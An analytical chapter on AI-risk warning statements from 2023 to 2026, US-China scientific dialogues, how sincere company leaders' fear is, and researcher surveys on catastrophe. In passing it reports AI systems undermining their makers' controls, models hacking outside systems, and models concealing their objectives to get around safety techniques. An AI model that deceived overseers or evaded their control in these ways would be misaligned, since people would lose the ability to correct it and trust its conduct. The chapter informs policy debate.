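In an assurance game, a government afraid of AI holds back only if it has reason to think its rival is afraid too. Public statements are the easiest way to spread that knowledge. Between March 2023 and July 2026, scientists, company leaders, governments and Nobel laureates issued seven prominent warnings about AI, several of which drew on nuclear history. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto won publicity in 1955 and changed no government's policy that year, but it led to a lasting dialogue through Pugwash. The AI statements can also be judged by whether they lead to lasting dialogue.

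### The statements of 2023

The earliest statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, appeared on 22 March 2023. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The labs would use the time to write safety rules that outside experts could audit. If they did not pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

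More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the early signatories, along with the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of the three companies paused. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it believed the big labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on. If so, the labs were in an assurance game, and a joint promise might have been enough to get them to pause.

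The organisers suggested defining the limit by the amount of computation used to train a system, which most researchers considered a good guide to its power. They also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of that computation, and replied that this point had come.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, asked for much less and had more powerful signatories. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It is 22 words long, addresses nobody in particular and proposes no action. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed.

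The signatories also include a Russian, Albert Efimov, and at least four academics from Chinese institutions. One of these academics is Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. But none of the prominent signatories was running a Chinese AI developer. An American official would have learned from the list that some Chinese scientists were worried, but very little about the views of the people in China who decide how fast to build AI.

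The organisers wanted the statement to create common knowledge, so it mattered that the names were real. The Center for AI Safety says its staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. People had added false names to the earlier pause letter before the institute was ready to publish it. But even if every signature is real, the heads of three rival companies can know that they all fear the technology, and that each knows the others do, without knowing whether the others would slow down if one of them did.

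Governments made their own statement that autumn, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China but not Russia. These governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and traced it to the "most significant capabilities" of the most advanced AI models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they mentioned problems of control but not extinction.

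The governments agreed to study the risks together, support an international network of safety research and meet again. They encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They qualified their intentions, including the promise to act, with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The declaration is a non-binding statement, which is level 1 on the scale of commitments.

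Still, the Bletchley Declaration came close to the public acknowledgement that Russell and his colleagues had requested in vain. The American and Soviet leaders did not jointly declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" until November 1985, thirty years after the manifesto. The United States and China endorsed a common warning about AI less than eight months after the pause letter. But the 1985 declaration ruled out fighting a nuclear war, while the governments at Bletchley agreed only that there was a danger, which each of them could believe while developing AI as fast as before.

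### Calls for bans and slower development

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including former heads of state, diplomats and Nobel laureates, called on governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI should never cross. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gives the examples of AI impersonating a human being and AI copying itself. Hinton signed, as did a co-founder of OpenAI and the head of information security at Anthropic.

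A month later the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. The statement now has about 134,000 signatures. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* lists Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the first 2,000 or so signatories. The organisers quoted warnings by Altman and Musk, but neither signed.

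Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who did sign, said that this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description understates the proposal, because a company that could not meet the conditions would have to stop, perhaps for decades. A law on these lines would therefore be a binding cap.

On 29 July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research.

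Amodei signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta's presence is a change from 2023. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing these before the government got involved. One OpenAI employee compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

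In *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, Clarke (2026) rightly calls the employees' request vague. They asked the government only to help make a slowdown possible, not to slow anything down. But the difficulty of verification has limited what rivals could agree on since the test-ban talks. If nobody can yet detect a secret training run, it is sensible to ask the government to fund the research that would make detection possible, and an official can grant that request without giving up anything.

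The Nobel laureates' declaration had appeared two weeks earlier. More than 200 people, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met from 14 to 16 July at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Over a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration at Rome's city hall (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, *AI for peace*, 2026). The signatories included Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, both winners of the peace prize (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026).

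The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. It also calls on governments to forbid fully automated recursive self-improvement unless someone can monitor and stop it, and to enable a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. It ends with Russell and Einstein's appeal to remember your humanity and forget the rest.

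The participants in Rome took a gloomier view of nuclear history than Hendrycks, who said in 2023 that the world had cooperated successfully. They said humanity had a chance at the start of the nuclear age to avoid living in permanent fear, and failed to take it. They also rejected the idea that lasting security could rest on fear. This challenges the hope that frightened leaders will restrain themselves, although the laureates were mainly criticizing the threat of mutual destruction. Like Russell, they wanted people to fear the weapons and be less afraid of one another.

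### Comparison with the manifesto

The table compares the seven AI texts with the manifesto.

| Text | The danger | The demand | Signatories from rival powers | Signatories' stake in the technology | Institution that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, July 1955 | Specific: fallout from hydrogen bombs could end the human race | General: admit that world war is useless and settle disputes peacefully | One from the Eastern bloc, none from the Soviet Union | Small: mostly academic scientists | Pugwash, two years later |
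| Pause letter, March 2023 | General: lost jobs, propaganda, loss of control | Specific: six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | The best-known names were Western | Mixed: academics and heads of smaller AI companies | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | General: extinction, with no account of how | None | Several Chinese academics and a Russian | Large: heads of three leading companies | None directly |
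| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Fairly specific: cyberattacks, biotechnology, loss of control | General: study the risks and cooperate | The US and Chinese governments | Large: governments that want AI's benefits | More summits and an international scientific report |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Fairly specific: self-copying and impersonation, for example | Fairly specific: an international agreement | Private individuals only | Mixed: includes senior company staff | None |
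| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | General: AI that could outthink people and wipe them out | Specific: a ban until two conditions are met | Private individuals only | Small for most | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Specific: automated AI research that outruns human control | General: develop the means to slow down | No prominent signatory from a Chinese company | Very large: the people building it | None yet |
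| Rome declaration, July 2026 | Fairly specific: AI in nuclear command, recursive self-improvement | Mixed: a treaty on nuclear command, a slowdown with no set speed | Private individuals only | Small for most | None yet |

Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) was precise about the danger but vague about the remedy. It explained that a bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, that an explosion near the ground would throw radioactive particles into the upper air, and that this dust had already poisoned a Japanese fishing crew. It added that the men who knew most were the gloomiest. The two most specific AI demands, the six-month pause and the ban on superintelligence, came with much less detailed accounts of how the disaster would happen. The 1955 signatories could point to an accident with a hydrogen bomb, but in 2025 nobody had yet built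 a superintelligence, so there was no comparable accident to cite.

The signatories had to negotiate even a vague remedy. The communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added a note that all countries must agree to any limits on national sovereignty, and that the limits must serve all of them. The American geneticist Hermann Muller did not want the West to disarm alone, so he insisted that giving up nuclear weapons must go with a balanced reduction of all armaments. Both men signed despite disagreeing about what each bloc would have to give up, which is a useful precedent for scientists in Washington and Beijing.

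The AI texts also show a trade-off between how much a statement demands and who will sign it. The heads of the three leading American companies all signed the statement that asked for nothing, but none signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. The governments at Bletchley likewise recognised the danger but set no limit. Seven texts are not much evidence, and a chief executive can have good reasons to reject a particular pause, such as doubting that everyone would observe it. But we would expect this pattern if powerful people find it much easier to share a fear than to accept a restriction.

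### When the builders sign the warning

None of the manifesto's eleven signatories ran a weapons programme. Joliot-Curie came closest, having led France's atomic energy commission until the government dismissed him in 1950. The heads of several leading AI labs, however, signed the 2023 extinction statement. The equivalent in Russell's time would have been signatures from the directors of the American and Soviet bomb laboratories.

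There is a good case that the AI warnings are stronger because company leaders signed them. The scientists of 1945 and 1955 had to persuade a government, and mostly failed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could each have slowed his own company's work without a change in the law. They also knew things that outsiders did not, because a company can test a system for months before releasing it. A chief executive who says in public that his industry might kill everyone gives regulators a reason to act, and his statement can be quoted against him in a lawsuit. Russell's signatories took personal risks in the Cold War, but few of them put a business at risk.

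The opposite case starts with what the signatories had to gain. Company heads who warn that AI could end humanity are also telling investors and customers that it is extraordinarily powerful. Rules written in response may suit large companies, which can afford to comply, better than small ones. As soon as the pause letter appeared, critics objected that it hyped AI, and its organisers replied that many leading scientists did expect such powerful systems. That defence is more convincing from a professor than from someone selling the product. The company heads may have been sincere, but readers in Beijing and Washington could not simply assume so.

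A bigger problem is that people with the power to act chose to sign a statement that required no action. The pause letter's organisers had recommended a different precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. As with AI in 2023, the people who warned of the hazards were the ones doing the work, but the biologists stopped some of their own experiments before they met to write rules for resuming them. They had less to lose, since the biotechnology industry barely existed and no rival power was likely to overtake them in a year.

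The three company heads also had less power than it seems. If one had slowed down alone, the other two could have passed him, and if all three had slowed down, Meta and the Chinese developers would still have been free to continue. In the worked example's terms, their signatures could persuade others that p was high, but did not make being left behind any less harmful. Chinese officials could also see that the three companies went on building larger models, which was better evidence of what the companies would do than a sentence about extinction.

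The builders' signatures probably made the warning harder to dismiss but did little to make restraint more likely. They were most useful to others afterwards. A politician who proposes a limit can now point out that the companies themselves described the danger, which nobody could have said of the weapons laboratories in 1955.

The employees' statement of 2026 resembles the Franck Report of 1945 more than it resembles the manifesto. In both cases, people building a dangerous technology asked their own government to aim for an international arrangement before a race became unstoppable. But unlike Franck's committee of Chicago scientists, the AI employees could publish their names and threaten to work elsewhere, and some of their bosses signed with them. They have far more bargaining power than the committee had, although they have so far used it to ask for research.

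### The scientists' dialogue

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto led to a working channel in the 1950s because scientists kept meeting after the press conference. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, started it in October 2023. The first three had signed the extinction statement five months earlier. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organised five meetings in the first two and a half years, and the scientists published a joint text after each one. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

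| Meeting | Date | What the participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | The world needs coordinated action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that copies or improves itself without human involvement, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice | September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good", and states need emergency agreements and ways to verify safety claims |
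| Shanghai | July 2025 | Some AI systems already undermine their makers' control, so there should be verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate them |
| London | April 2026 | States should jointly prevent the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The texts became more specific as the meetings went on. At Venice the scientists proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which printed the statement, includes the idea of making market access depend on meeting global standards. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, this would give companies a commercial reason to comply even if they did not fear AI.

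IDAIS most resembles Pugwash in who attends from the communist side. The Chinese participants have included Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and staff of a research academy under China's industry ministry. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, expressed enthusiasm. In Shanghai the scientists again met senior officials, along with executives of Chinese technology companies. The organisers report no comparable meeting with senior American officials in their summaries. Early Pugwash had the same imbalance between Soviet insiders and Western outsiders.

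Chinese AI companies are also better represented than the leading American ones. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. The first four texts had 19 to 32 signatories each, of whom only Sam Bowman of Anthropic worked for a leading American AI company. The American chief executives who signed the extinction statement have not joined the dialogue, which might help them learn whether their Chinese competitors would hold back.

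Unlike Pugwash, IDAIS publishes a text after every meeting. A joint statement spreads common knowledge and gives officials something to read. But Pugwash's confidential talks let physicists suggest concessions that nobody would put in a public declaration. IDAIS may hold private talks like these too, but outsiders would probably not learn about them for decades, when archives open.

IDAIS's effect on policy is hard to trace. Its red lines of March 2024 seem to have influenced the global call of September 2025, since both include a rule against AI that copies itself, and Hinton signed both. That shows an idea spreading from two dozen scientists to a much larger group, but not to a government. *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, reports that China's government released a plan with detailed safety proposals at the 2025 Shanghai conference where IDAIS met on the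 sidelines. It also reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned about recursive self-improvement at the conference. IDAIS may have influenced his view, or he may have reached it on his own. Historians have the same difficulty tracing Pugwash's influence on the Soviet proposals of 1962.

The London meeting put more emphasis on misuse. The scientists warned that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger. Governments may find misuse easier to act on, because Washington and Beijing can both want to keep such tools from terrorists without slowing their own research. But like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such an agreement would leave both powers free to keep building.

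### The Brookings-Tsinghua talks

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that two private foundations paid for the early rounds and that the teams met in neutral countries. The teams moved online during the pandemic, and the same experts kept coming back under different presidents (Brookings, 2025), a kind of continuity that Pugwash benefited from.

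The two teams have devoted much of their work to defining terms. Early on, neither could be sure what the other meant by basic terms, so each wrote its own definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) presents the two versions together. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms about risk and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They added one more in January 2026. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant quoted by China Daily, said that comparing definitions helped show where the two sides' ideas of risk differed. A treaty would need this kind of work, because an inspector cannot enforce a limit on something the parties define differently. But the teams defined only ten risk terms in about a year, and the technology is changing much faster than that.

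The evidence of a result is strongest for the talks. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork. The timing fits, and the teams had discussed the subject. But the claim comes from an institution that ran the talks, so, like Millionshchikov's report on Pugwash, it needs support from someone with less to gain.

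The presidents' agreement also didn't require either government to give up something it wanted, so it was hardly restraint by the definition used here. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human involved in every such decision, and no Chinese leader is likely to want a machine that could start a war without him. The agreement was a statement with no inspections, but it may still help in a crisis if each side worries less that the other's computers are about to launch.

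Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust. In a July podcast from Brookings (2026), one of the American participants said that if any set of issues united the two countries, it was "mutual anxiety" about AI's effect on their security. The participant worried that AI might help them stumble into a war. This shared fear differs from the fear of losing control of AI itself, and it supports different limits. For example, a government could keep AI out of its nuclear command system while racing to build superintelligence.

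In October 2025 American and Chinese former officials and experts met in Beijing for the eighth round of another unofficial dialogue, on the digital economy, and approved a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The agenda included semiconductors, which matters because chips are the part of AI that inspectors could most easily count. Pugwash itself has also taken up AI, and helped to organise the Rome assembly, where its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, said that humanity stood at "another historic crossroads", according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

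Official talks have begun to overtake the unofficial ones. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Seven years of work by Brookings and Tsinghua may have helped, but there are other plausible motives. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington would want that information even if it did not fear AI.

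None of this is slow compared with Pugwash, whose first conference came fifteen years before the ABM Treaty. IDAIS is only three years old. But if the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are right about how soon AI research could be automated, the scientists have less than fifteen years.

The AI scientists also lack an argument as good as the one against missile defence, which appealed to each country's own safety. They can make a similar appeal about criminals using cyberweapons, but for superintelligence they have to persuade an official that a system his own engineers built might escape their control, and that this danger outweighs the advantage of having it first. IDAIS made a start in Shanghai by collecting cases in which AI systems had undermined their makers' controls. An official who reads those cases may decide to stop, or he may order his engineers to fix the problem before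 the Americans do.

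## How sincere and how widely shared is the fear of AI?

A chief executive who warns that AI could kill everyone may not believe it. Even if he does, the warning will change little unless policymakers in Washington and Beijing believe it too. The best evidence of sincerity is what people have given up because of their fear. Several large surveys measure how widely researchers share the fear, but political and military leaders rarely answer surveys.

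### Two stock-market plans

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders joined calls in September 2026 for slower AI development. Each company therefore had an unusual opportunity to show its sincerity by giving up money. On 11 September, Sam Altman ruled out a public offering that year. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that, with so much happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

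But OpenAI had been leaning towards delaying its public offering for months. In June it said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Fortune. The Decoder reported the same month that volatile markets and the poor performance of SpaceX's new shares had worried OpenAI's advisers. The main reason for waiting seemed to be that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, up from $730 billion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that by the end of September OpenAI was instead seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

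A sacrifice is evidence of fear only if someone without the fear would probably have acted differently. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that a frightened OpenAI would have delayed, and a 70 percent chance that an OpenAI that cared only about the markets would have. A reader who initially put the chance that the fear was real at 50 percent should then raise it to just 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but the June reports make a large gap between the two probabilities hard to believe. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

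In the prospectus it published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. Nolan (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company went ahead with its offering in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, had already written in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Dario Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

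The offering is less damning than that suggests, because a company head who expects his rivals to build the technology anyway needs money to keep up with them, however frightened he is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which he calls its core business plan. Amodei is therefore pursuing the very thing he wants a speed limit on. This doesn't show whether his fear is sincere, because someone who feared AI and distrusted his competitors would do the same as someone who wasn't afraid.

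Anthropic gave up little by warning investors, because American law punishes companies that hide serious risks from the people buying their shares. Still, the filing counts against the view that the talk of doom is a sales pitch. If it were, Anthropic should have emphasized it while selling stock, but Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger quite a lot.

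Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that its leaders will risk losing business over a principle. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the fight may drive customers away. However, the principle concerned what governments should do with AI, so the dispute is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders fear that AI will escape everyone's control.

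### Resignations and early writings

People who resign usually give up more than companies that postpone a share sale. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He warned that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), and one of his colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Coxon left shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. So many people had issued similar warnings that Lichtenberg, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), asked why this one caught the public's attention.

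Geoffrey Hinton also left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of extinction as 50 percent. Such departures are good evidence that those who leave are sincere, but they can mislead us about how worried their former colleagues are. The public hears from researchers who leave in alarm but seldom from those who stay because they aren't worried. These resignations also leave the decisions to people who are less afraid.

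Statements made before the companies had anything to sell are harder to dismiss as advertising. In a 2015 blog post, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). He thought a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal.

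Altman said much the same in private. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He asked whether they should start a Manhattan Project for AI. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman's fear at the time was probably sincere, and it persuaded him to enter the race.

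### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Critics call the companies' warnings marketing or attempted regulatory capture, an industry's effort to get rules that suit it. Some of these critics have business interests too. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller AI company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2023, weeks after the leaders of both companies signed the extinction statement, he called debates about AI and human extinction an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction*). David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy built on fear-mongering, according to Fortune (2026).

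Anthropic's timing has not helped it appear sincere. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

Sacks repeated his accusation on a podcast in August (Fortune, 2026). Amodei, who rarely uses social media, had answered the podcast's criticisms with a long post. He denied that he was responsible for the public's gloom about AI but admitted that the industry had a trust problem (Fortune, 2026). He also rejected the idea that governments must choose between regulation that concentrates power and letting everyone have the technology.

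Karpf's version of the charge is more persuasive because he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to require its competitors to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out, and it wants everyone to slow down while it is winning.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. Evaluators who enter by invitation have no such backing. If they earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

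A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make people safer. And a company that mainly wanted favourable rules from Washington would hardly have picked a fight with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei for asking too little. He expected very powerful AI within one or two years, yet wanted governments to begin with transparency laws and add stricter ones later. California took almost three years after the release of ChatGPT to pass even a fairly light transparency law. Asking for so little would be odd if Amodei were using fear to obtain heavy regulation, though it would make sense if he wanted light regulation.

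Amodei and the Altman of 2015 probably meant their warnings, but neither has quit the race out of fear. A rival needs to know whether either man would accept a limit that put him at a disadvantage.

### What researchers and forecasters believe

The group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extinction since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey. A team at University College London later ran a larger survey, published in March as *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Three smaller or more specialised studies are more recent. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with leading researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used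 the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel.

| Study | Who answered, and when | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 researchers published at leading AI venues, 2023 | The probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, on one version of the question |
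| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, June and July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field and colleagues | 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, August and September 2025 | The automation of AI research | 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | The chance that each of 24 risks turns catastrophic in five years, for example with over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |
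| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May and June 2026 | The chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The 5 percent in the first row is a probability, while the 3 percent in the second is a share of people. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Respondents in London's survey most often named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent), while another 4 percent named alignment and control. Only 9 percent thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

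The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

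The median would mean little if mainly worried people had answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much this can matter. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50 percent before it began, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that its own sample was not skewed in this way. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. That last finding doesn't fully answer Dietterich, though, because someone who has never considered extinction may answer 5 percent simply because the question implies that extinction is possible.

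AI Impacts in turn criticises the London survey for a response rate of 4 percent, compared with its own 15 percent. The London team reports 7.6 percent. Both figures for the London survey are correct. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the survey and 4,260 (about 4 percent) gave answers that the team used.

The typical researcher therefore seems to regard an AI catastrophe as unlikely but possible. AI Impacts has found a median estimate of at least 5 percent in every survey wave it has reported, so the concern is not new. Whether a risk of that size would make two rivals hold back depends on how bad they expect a catastrophe to be, as in the worked example. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers disagreed about whether slower progress would be better for humanity.

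People at the leading companies tend to be more worried. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, a figure that includes outcomes other than extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates for extinction alone. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

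These individuals spoke up because they were alarmed, so their estimates may not be typical of their colleagues'. Company researchers may be more worried because they see the newest systems first, but the companies also attract people who already believed that AI would change everything. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from each cause.

### The case that the fear is mistaken

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known case against the fear in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, technologies that change the world a great deal, but over decades and under human control.

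They first distinguish inventing something from using it. A laboratory can improve an AI model in months, but a hospital or a bank needs years to change how it works, and the more dangerous a task is, the longer it will take to hand that task over to AI. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. This delay gives people time to discover problems and write rules.

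Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. In their view, the harm a very clever system can do is limited by its access to money, machines and computer networks, and people decide what access to give it. People can restrict its permissions, monitor it and install fail-safes, as engineers do with other dangerous equipment, without first proving that its goals are good. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. They would rather make society resilient than try to keep AI in a few hands, because concentrating it creates its own dangers. If they are right, leaders who refuse to let fear of AI slow them down are not making a tragic mistake.

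O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this view, since most researchers worry about how people will use AI and few about superintelligence. But researchers' opinions from mid-2024 are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The forecasting panel's answers show more clearly that much of the dispute about danger is about how fast AI will advance. Its experts put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1 percent if it matches or surpasses the best humans. For a catastrophe by 2050, the figures are 1 and 5 percent.

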